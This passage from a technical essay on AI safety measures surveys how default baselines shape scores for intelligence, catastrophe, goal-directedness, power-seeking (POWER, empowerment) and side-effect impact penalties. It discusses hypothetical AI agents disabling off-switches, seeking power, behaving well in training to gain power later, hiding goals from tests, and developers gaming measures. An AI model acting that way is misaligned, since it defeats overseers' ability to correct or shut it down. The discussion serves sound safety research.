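The new prior corresponds to a machine on which every ordinary program is 10 bits longer, much less than the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ. This score therefore can't have an invariance theorem like the one for complexity.

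A second construction, the dogmatic prior, can favour any computable policy. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the chosen policy, but stops all rewards forever the first time the agent does anything else. An agent that believes this prior will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience doesn't correct the belief, because an agent that never departs from the policy never learns what would happen if it did.

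For any computable policy, including doing nothing, Leike and Hutter can therefore find a universal prior under which the policy scores as close to the maximum as they like. They also consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same prior as the measure. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's score on the original measure can fall almost to the minimum. For example, if the prior favors a policy that predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will copy that policy and do worse than random guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors among the reasons AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

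Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". They show that bad machines exist, but they call their own machines unnatural, and they don't show that ordinary programming languages disagree about ordinary agents. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, though. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the stable ranking he wanted doesn't exist.

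Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. A limit on translator length also gives little protection against a prior that favours doing nothing, because the description of the dogmatic machine has to include the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is very short. A developer who wants a high score for an idle system could therefore use such a prior and stay within a limit that excludes priors favouring more complicated policies.

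### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points, and only the second relies on simplicity. The first is the baseline value, which is the value with no agent. The second is the orthogonal value, which is the value of a sequence of future states that is independent of what the designer wants and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one with the shortest program for calculating the probability of each next state.

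The degree of catastrophe, η, is the fraction of the gap between these two values that the agent loses. Marklund and colleagues considered using the worst possible outcome as the lower value, but a malicious agent would aim for that outcome. They are more concerned about agents that cause harm while pursuing something else, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest.

In their grid example, the wanted square $S^+$ and the unwanted square $S^-$ are equally likely to be anywhere. The reward at square $s$ is

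$$r(s) = e^{-d(s,S^+)^2/50} - e^{-d(s,S^-)^2/50},$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between two squares. People have already moved the world fairly close to $S^+$. Without the agent, they move it one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step, and otherwise leave it where it is. This produces the baseline value of about 7.8, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before.

The orthogonal value is zero because, before we know which squares the designer prefers, every square is as likely to be near the wanted one as near the unwanted one. Any sequence of squares chosen without regard to the preferences has the same expected value, so it doesn't matter which sequence is simplest. If designers usually wanted squares in one corner, staying there would have a positive expected value even when chosen without regard to this designer's preferences, and the orthogonal value could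 depend on the programming language.

Both values, like the agent's performance, are averages over the designer's uncertainty. Suppose a way of building agents has a one-in-ten chance of reducing the value to 0 and otherwise raises it to 9. Its expected performance is 8.1, which is above the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic to any degree under this definition. A regulator worried about the one-in-ten chance would need another measure.

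Simplicity matters more in their second example, the building game Minecraft. The world has a billion cells, each containing one of 440 kinds of block, including air. A player has spent a long time building a city and would go on improving it without the agent. If every arrangement of blocks is equally likely at each step, the result is almost certainly a jumble with no buildings. In Python, the formula for this distribution takes 12 symbols:

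`1/440**10**9`

Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program of 12 symbols or fewer would make a good city likely, because the program would have to describe what people like about cities. For the same reason, a program that short could hardly produce the city the designer would most hate, one in which every building looks like a giant spider. The simplest future is therefore much worse than a good city but much better than the worst case.

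They expect the same conclusion in all commonly used programming languages, which seems plausible, but the exact value of η could change with the language. A world filled with air takes 13 symbols in Python, `s==(0,)*10**9`, only one more than the jumble, so a slightly different language could make the empty world the simplest. Suppose the city is worth 100, the jumble 0 and the empty world 20, and an agent reduces the value to 40. The agent has lost 60% of the difference between the city and the jumble, but 75% of the difference between the city and the empty world. A rule that prohibits losses above 70% would allow the agent's action if η were calculated in Python and prohibit it if η were calculated in the other language.

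They also prove a general limit on what simple distributions can produce. The probability that a distribution produces a member of a given set, such as the good cities, is at most the largest share of programs that print a member of the set, times a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the distribution's own program. For a 12-symbol program and an alphabet of 100 symbols, the factor is at least 10<sup>26</sup>. The limit therefore excludes good cities only if fewer than one program in 10<sup>26</sup> prints one, and that share also depends on the language. Marklund and colleagues accept that one could design a language in which the best city is the simplest state, and call such cases pathological. In such a language, the orthogonal value could exceed the baseline value, and their definition would no longer make sense.

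This is still a safer use of simplicity than Legg and Hutter's, because their score depends on the exact weight of every environment. To call the loss of the city catastrophic, we only need the simplest futures to be bad in every language people actually use.

### Complexity as a fact about the world

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was uneasy about relying on somebody's probabilities. One person replied that Kolmogorov complexity solves this problem. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. The person who replied thinks a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, but is still working on the mathematics.

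Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* makes a related argument using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. The demon must record where the molecules came from, so it can continue only while it has free memory. If the record contains a pattern, the demon can compress it and free some space. The amount of space it can free depends on the record itself, not on what an observer believes about it.

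The choice of language matters very little for something like an ice cube. Melting 18 grams of ice adds about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits of entropy, so a disagreement of even ten thousand bits between two languages is negligible. But the room of ten objects contains only 10 bits, so the language can determine the result. Daniel C also accepts that someone has to divide the physical states into cells before measuring their complexity, so the choice of partition remains.

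Falling complexity is also a poor test of whether an agent is achieving its goal. An empty Minecraft world is simpler than a city, so by this test an agent that destroys the city is optimizing, while the player who built it on empty land was not. Daniel C's argument avoids this problem because it concerns how much optimization a system is capable of, not what the system has achieved.

Another participant in the forum discussion argued that every measure of optimization needs a prior over what would otherwise have happened, and that measures which claim to do without one contain it implicitly. This is true of complexity, because a state with a weight of $2^{-K(x)}$ has $K(x)$ bits of surprise. Measuring complexity is therefore the same as measuring surprise under the universal prior for a particular machine. Once we fix the machine and the cells, the complexity of a state doesn't depend on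 anyone's opinion. But we can't tell from its complexity what the agent changed, since a tidy room is equally simple whether the robot or the owner tidied it.

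## Random actions and random goals as the default

We can score a system by its choices rather than its results, measuring how much better a goal predicts those choices than chance does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG's baseline is an agent that takes every available action with equal probability.

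### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. A goal alone doesn't predict much, because a clumsy agent and a skilful one can have the same goal and behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the agent could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is only one decision to make, this policy has the form

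$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta u(s,a')}},$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$. This is exponential tilting again, applied to the random policy. If $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and if $\beta$ is very large the best action is almost certain. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the agent best:

$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{\text{decisions}} \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a\mid s) - \ln\frac{1}{N}\right)\right],$$

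where $N$ is the number of available actions.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. It can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. The best $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which gives a probability of 0.8 that the mouse goes towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random moves, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69.

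Because $\beta$ is fitted to the behaviour, the score doesn't depend on the unit of utility. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018. The fitted $\beta$ can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the agent does worse than chance.

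They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without going over the cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows the agent one square towards the cliff. In one experiment, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the best policy's moves with random ones, and the score fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose. In another, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score fell as the goal grew, because more policies reach a larger goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

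They also calculated a score without assuming the goal was known, using a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicts the agent's behavior. This score stayed high when the goal grew. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the network could fit a utility function for the harder goal of reaching only those squares.

### Relabelling the mouse's moves

The random baseline depends on how the measurer lists the actions. Suppose the measurer lists walking away from the cheese and running away from it as two actions. If the mouse does each 10% of the time, it still gets the cheese 80% of the time, as before. But an agent choosing at random among the three actions gets the cheese only a third of the time, so the mouse's score rises to 0.46. If the measurer instead lists two ways of going towards the cheese and one of leaving it, the random agent gets the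 cheese two thirds of the time, and the mouse's score falls to 0.04.

| Actions on the list | Random agent gets the cheese | Mouse that succeeds 80% of the time | Mouse that always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| One right, two wrong | 33% | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| Two right, one wrong | 67% | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Four right, one wrong | 80% | 0 | 0.22 |

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time can score higher than one that always reaches it, if the two have different lists of possible moves. If five of the six moves on the list are right, a random agent succeeds 83% of the time. The 80% mouse does worse than that, so its best $\beta$ is negative, as though it were avoiding the cheese.

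This is the same problem as splitting outcomes under equal weighting. The mouse's score is the relative entropy of its success rate from the random agent's, so the list of actions affects the score only by setting the random agent's success rate. A measurer could keep the score at 0.19 by giving "towards" and "away" a probability of 1/2 each and dividing each half among its variants, but someone then has to decide which actions are variants of the same move. A developer who wants a system to seem less goal-directed could list many equivalent ways of succeeding.

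MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change when a measurer replaces a yes-or-no variable with a more detailed one. If a goal can be any function of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the measurer leaves out the variable that the system is trying to control.

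### Random policies against random rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy at random. One is to draw it uniformly from all policies. The other is to draw a reward function uniformly and then take a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as goal-directed if it is much more likely to come from a random reward than from a random draw:

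$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

The mouse has four deterministic policies: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left and always go right. A random draw gives each a probability of 1/4. If rewards depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, going to it is optimal for half of them and avoiding it is optimal for the other half. Going to the cheese then scores 2, and always going left scores 0. If rewards can also depend on which side the mouse ends up on, with an independent reward for each combination of side and cheese, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal and score 1. The ratio therefore depends on which rewards the measurer considers possible. Like MEG, it also depends on the list of actions. With two ways of leaving the cheese, there are nine policies, and going to the cheese scores 4.5 instead of 2 when rewards depend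 only on the cheese.

These probabilities are usually impractical to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a policy was generated. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that the policy came from a random reward, and both origins were equally likely beforehand, the ratio is $p/(1-p)$. They tried this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state when it could have moved. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and passed through states with more exits.

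They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems, using either every token or one random token per text as the training signal. The single token was meant to resemble a reward that an agent rarely receives. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still tell which kind of training a model had received when tested on another set of problems. This shows that the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but it's weak evidence about goals, because a model can learn from a few tokens without planning far ahead.

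### POWER and the symmetry argument

Passing through states with many exits keeps an agent's options open, which is useful for many different goals. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called POWER, which averages over random goals. (Attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting side effects, also considers how well an agent could achieve a range of goals.) Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the definition:

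$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from state $s$, with each step's reward counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

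Suppose a robot is about to enter an end state, where it will stay forever. The rewards of the end states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the robot can reach only one end state, its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. If it can reach two, it will choose the better one, so its POWER is the average of the higher reward, 2/3. If it can reach $n$ end states, its POWER is $n/(n+1)$.

Suppose a robot can switch off, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which leads to either "docked in the kitchen" or "docked in the hall". Staying on gives it more POWER. But suppose the robot can also choose a red, green or blue standby light when it switches off, and the modeller lists these as three end states. Switching off now gives it a POWER of 3/4, more than staying on does. If every goal ignored the light's colour, the three states would always have the same reward, and the POWER of switching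 off would still be 1/2. The increase comes entirely from assuming that the rewards for the three colours are independent.

The theorems about POWER don't require uniform or independent rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain the argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose death has a utility of 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, so he should go left. Swapping death's utility with the apple's makes the apple best, and swapping it with the cherry's makes the cherry best. There are six ways to assign the three numbers to the three outcomes. Going left is best in two of them, and going right is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers.

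Turner and Tadepalli call the set of all rearrangements of a utility function its orbit. In these theorems, "most goals" favour survival if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour survival as strictly favour death. In Pac-Man, at least twice as many members favour survival. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved that if one position offers all the futures that another does, once we swap some of the state names, then the first position has at least as much POWER for most goals in this sense.

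Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. It works whenever changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. In one of their examples, an agent's setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent lets Pac-Man die only when the number is 1. Five out of six settings lead to survival, compared with four out of six when the settings are utilities. The outcomes are the same in both cases, so the size of the majority depends on what we count as a setting. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings.

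### Does the distribution carry the conclusion?

Thorstad uses an example called Dreamland to draw the opposite conclusion from the counting argument. The designer replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. A random goal favours switching the robot off with probability 1/3 when there is one way to be off and two ways to be on. If the robot can show any of three colours of light when off, there are three ways to be off, and the probability rises to 3/5.

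Someone who accepts the result for Dreamland also has to accept that designers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it no longer relies on counting states, because deciding which states an agent would regard as alike means making claims about its goals.

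In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a fairly decent agent to mug, insult or murder her. Similarly, designers choose rewards for a purpose, so we can't infer how often they will choose a dangerous one from the proportion of all possible rewards that would be dangerous.

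Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will switch itself off. Rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with different values, for example if its designer had trained it in a slightly different environment. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward settings would train different goals into an agent, but label this speculation.

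Defenders of the theorems can reply that the result holds for every distribution that gives a utility function and its rearrangements the same probability, including ones where nearly every outcome is worthless or where rewards are strongly correlated. This symmetry assumption is much weaker than assuming uniform rewards. However, every such distribution treats all the listed states alike. For the five-state list, this excludes a distribution in which the three colours of standby light always have the same reward while the two docking places have rewards of their own. The theorem therefore guarantees the conclusion when the size and spread of the rewards change, but not when the list of states changes.

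Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument. The paper considers agents with random utility functions, drawn from any distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically, rules out no utility function and gives zero probability to complete indifference. An agent's power depends on which lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also offers a better lottery than any in the second for every utility function except complete indifference, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

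Survival often fits this description. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as being off by doing nothing, and can get other results too. This version of the argument compares what the agent can do, so it still holds after relabelling. If the robot can still switch off later, and the delay doesn't matter, staying on gives it five end states, three of which differ only in the colour of the standby light. Its POWER is 5/6 if it stays on and 3/4 if it switches off now. Ignoring the colours gives 3/4 and 1/2, which changes the gap but not the order.

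Tarsney gets weaker results when one set of lotteries matches part of another only after we rename the outcomes. Suppose going up leads to a lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more choice, since its first lottery is the one from going up with A and B swapped. But C has the same probability in all three lotteries, so an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. A random agent is therefore equally likely to go up or down.

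Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. The proof works for three or more outcomes, and this example uses four to keep the arithmetic simple. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the agent's expected utility in each position.

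| Distribution of goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Independent and uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three distributions treat the outcomes symmetrically. An easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and a hard-to-please agent wants the one good outcome. With independent uniform utilities, the two positions are equal. (The first two distributions rule out some utility functions, but Tarsney's conditions allow distributions arbitrarily close to them.) Measuring power with a single number therefore requires assuming something about what agents are likely to want.

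Tarsney thinks the argument is more useful for prediction when an agent could gain almost complete control, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome is useful for nearly any goal. It may be of little use in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Power in this sense also doesn't have to leave anyone worse off. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Thorstad similarly objects that an agent could seek POWER to help people or save whales.

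### Counting the goals of trained models

A similar dispute concerns the goals a model acquires in training. Some researchers worry that a model might behave well in training only to gain power later. One argument for this concern is that many possible goals would give a model a reason to do so, while few are the goals its designers want. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize.

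For example, suppose a network has to answer yes or no to 1,024 possible inputs, and its training data cover 1,000 of them. There are 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, ways to answer the remaining 24, and only one is entirely correct. If we give each way equal weight, we should expect the network to get about half of the new inputs right. Networks often do far better, so equal weights are a poor guide to what training produces. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for both mistakes.

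One reply is that we should count programs or settings of the network's parameters instead of patterns of answers. A program that applies one rule to every input is shorter than most programs that follow the rule on 1,000 inputs and then answer arbitrarily. If we give shorter programs more weight, we should expect networks to generalize, so the example doesn't refute every counting argument. But the argument about goals then depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent and which ones training tends to find. Listing many bad goals doesn't settle either question, because one simple goal could get more weight than all of them combined.

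Researchers can partly replace the count with data by training many models from different random starting points and recording how they behave in new situations. This gives a default distribution for that training method, but it's less useful for a future system trained differently, and it may miss a model that hides its goals during the test. Tarsney points out that precise probabilities may not matter much in practice, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be alarming.

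### Measuring power without a distribution over goals

Empowerment, a measure from 2005 by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, doesn't use goals at all. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about the state that follows:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits we learn about the action $A$ by observing the next state $S'$. Empowerment is the largest value of $I$ over all choices of the action probabilities $p(a)$. If actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. The robot that can only switch off has 0 bits, and the robot with two docking places has 1 bit. Listing an equivalent action twice doesn't change empowerment, which is an advantage over MEG. But counting three colours of standby light as different results raises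 the empowerment of the robot that can only switch off from 0 to 1.58 bits.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) objects that a loss of empowerment doesn't measure how much worse off someone is by their own standards. A person who loses the only option they cared about and gains two they don't want has more empowerment than before. Oberman wants to measure how much control a person loses to an AI that only gives advice, and rejects POWER for this purpose because a person has particular goals, not a random sample of all possible goals.

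Oberman starts by ordering positions by power instead of assigning each a number. Each policy gives a possible future, described by how much time the agent would spend in each state and what it would do there, with less weight on later times. One position is at least as powerful as another if it makes all of the other's futures possible. Equivalently, its best achievable value is at least as high for every possible utility function, so we don't need to say how likely each utility function is.

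The order leaves many pairs unranked. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave home and a poor person who can travel, each of whom can do things the other can't. Similarly, the robot can switch off for good or stay on for good, and neither choice leads to the other's end states. Neither therefore has more power under this order, however many colours the light has. POWER can rank these two options only because it assigns weights to the goals.

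Read literally, Oberman's definition also can't rank any two different starting states, because it counts time spent in the starting state. For any state, some goal values every state except that one, and under that goal it is always better to start elsewhere. We can avoid this by comparing only what happens after the start, as POWER does by subtracting $R(s)$. The problem doesn't affect Oberman's main comparison, which keeps the state the same and changes only how much the person relies on the advisor.

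In this comparison, a person follows the AI's advice with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise acts on their own plan. Their power is the value they can guarantee for each utility function $u$, whatever the advisor recommends:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\text{person's plan}}\;\min_{\text{advice}}\; V_u(x,\varepsilon)$$

Oberman proves that more reliance never raises this guarantee for any $u$, provided the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done alone. For example, suppose a person can do a worthwhile task, with value 1, or an easier one, with value 0. If they follow advice 30% of the time, they can guarantee an average of only 0.7. This is true even if the advisor always recommends the worthwhile task, because the advisor could stop. The measure therefore counts dependence as a loss of power even when the person's results are no worse.

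The advisor's power is instead the largest change the advisor could make to the probabilities of the person's future states and actions, compared with giving no advice. Oberman measures this change by total variation, the greatest difference in the probability of any event. This measure treats helpful and harmful changes alike, and it counts a minor change as much as a catastrophe if both shift the same amount of probability.

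To express the person's loss as a single number, Oberman has to add a utility function and a baseline. The utility function is the one the person had at the start, and the baseline is what they could have achieved alone at that time. Oberman accepts that this baseline can become outdated because people lose skills they don't use. Suppose a driver could find the way to ten places before using a navigation app, can find only six unaided a year later, and can reach all ten with the app. The app adds four places relative to the driver's present ability but none relative to their original ability.

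## Starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines for side effects

A side effect is an unnecessary change that an agent makes while doing a task, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. An impact penalty can discourage side effects, but it needs a baseline state for every time step. Most proposals use one of three baselines. In the table, $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $N(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ if the agent does nothing for one step, and $N^t$ is $N$ applied $t$ times.

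| Baseline | State at time $t$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $b_t = s_0$ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | $b_t = N^t(s_0)$ | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | $b_t = N(s_{t-1})$ | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action |

Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break at step 3. An agent lifts it off at step 1, sets it beside the belt, and then does nothing. At step 5, the starting-state baseline has the vase whole and on the belt, the inaction baseline has it broken, and the stepwise inaction baseline has it whole and beside the belt, where it actually is.

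*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline and connected each baseline with an assumption about why the world suits people. The starting-state baseline makes sense if the world was already in good order when the agent arrived, and the inaction baseline if processes already under way will put it in order. The stepwise inaction baseline allows for people who keep responding to what the agent does.

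### Computing a penalty

The formula for relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states, is:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$ and 0 otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which can be in four states. If the agent has broken the first vase, it can reach only the present state and the one with both vases broken. If both vases are whole in the baseline, the agent has lost access to two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. If only the second vase is broken in the baseline, the penalty is 1/4. If the first vase was going to break anyway, the penalty is 0.

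A discounted version sets $R$ to $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps needed to reach the state and $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. Making a state slower to reach then also increases the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a ten-step detour reduces $R$ from 1 to 0.90.

Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are often random. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $n$ goals and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

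$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s_t,a_t) - Q_i(s_t,\varnothing)\big|.$$

If an action raises the attainable reward for one goal from 3 to 5 and lowers it for another from 4 to 1, the penalty is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue its goals, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. The formula above uses stepwise inaction, but either deviation measure works with any of the three baselines.

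### Interference

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. After that, the agent can't reach any state in which the dish is still there. With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for this loss, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. The tidying robot that locks its owner out has the same incentive.

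*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so only the penalty matters. The penalty creates an incentive to interfere if some policy then does better than the baseline policy, which here is to always do nothing.

Both inaction baselines pass this test in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. An agent that does nothing always matches the baseline, so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible. The starting-state baseline fails whenever the agent can lower the penalty by preventing a change.

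Comparing the actual run with a baseline is harder when events are random. Suppose a person knocks over a vase on 10% of visits to a room. The agent should let this happen on those visits and leave the vase whole on the others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want the baseline to contain the same chance events as the actual run. Reusing the random seed achieves this in a simulator, but they don't know how to do it anywhere else.

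Comparing probability distributions, which Lindner and colleagues recommend for chaotic worlds, wouldn't help here. An agent that caught every vase the person knocked over and then broke one vase in ten itself would leave the distribution unchanged.

### Offsetting

In another test world, the vase starts on the conveyor belt, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off. Suppose the agent is penalized 1 for every step on which the vase is whole but would have been broken under the inaction baseline. If there are 15 such steps, an agent that keeps the vase safe scores 35, while one that collects the reward and puts the vase straight back on the belt scores almost 50.

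Changing the scale of the penalty doesn't remove the incentive to let the vase break once the agent has rescued it and collected the reward, because even a very small penalty per step is a reason to do so. Stepwise inaction does remove the incentive. After the rescue, the vase is whole in the baseline too, so each change counts only once, when the agent makes it.

Whether the agent has a reason to offset also depends on the deviation measure. With undiscounted relative reachability, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty under either inaction baseline, because the agent can still reach all the states with a broken vase, so there is nothing to offset. The starting-state baseline also passes this test, but only because the vase was whole at the start. Under that baseline, a robot rewarded once for carrying a crate across a room would have a reason to carry it back.

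Naiff and Goel think offsetting is more dangerous when the original action was long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, a robot that built a bridge would still have a reason to demolish it ten years later, when thousands of people drive across it to work.

### Delayed effects

Suppose an agent on a balcony drops a vase, which hits the ground two steps later. If the penalty is the number of broken vases that are whole in the baseline, the agent is not penalized under a stepwise inaction baseline. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it, so it is broken in the baseline too.

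The usual repair is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. The penalty compares a forecast from the actual state with a forecast from the baseline state. Just after the agent lets go, the vase breaks in the first forecast and stays in the agent's hands in the second. Krakovna and colleagues compare the forecasts at every later time, giving a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ to the time $k$ steps ahead. The vase is broken from two steps ahead onwards, so the penalty is

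$$(1-\gamma)(\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \gamma^2,$$

or 0.81 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. At later steps, the vase breaks in both forecasts, so there is no further penalty. Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at only one later time. This is simpler, but it misses any damage that happens after that time.

Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show another reason that attainable utility needs rollouts. A robot will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. If each step's reward counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.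 If the rollout assumes that the robot does nothing more, the penalty reflects the larger difference.

Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent jumps, it can't prepare for the landing in an inaction rollout because it takes no further actions, so the penalty may include a fall that would never happen. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead.

Rollouts also don't help when the task requires an action that starts something harmful. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The table shows the agent's total penalty if each vase counts as 1, using the final state for the inaction baseline.

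| What the agent does | Inaction | Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | Stepwise with rollouts, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes the door | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast is based on the agent leaving the door open. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty counts any change from the baseline, saving the vase increases it.

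A designer could reverse the penalty when the agent closes the door, but a rule that rewards the agent for every loss it prevents would also reward it for taking the sushi off the belt.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example. An agent has to accelerate a car to reach its destination, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the forecast when the agent accelerates includes the collision, so the agent is penalized for it whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on adds no penalty and braking may add some. Under the inaction baseline, the car never moved and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

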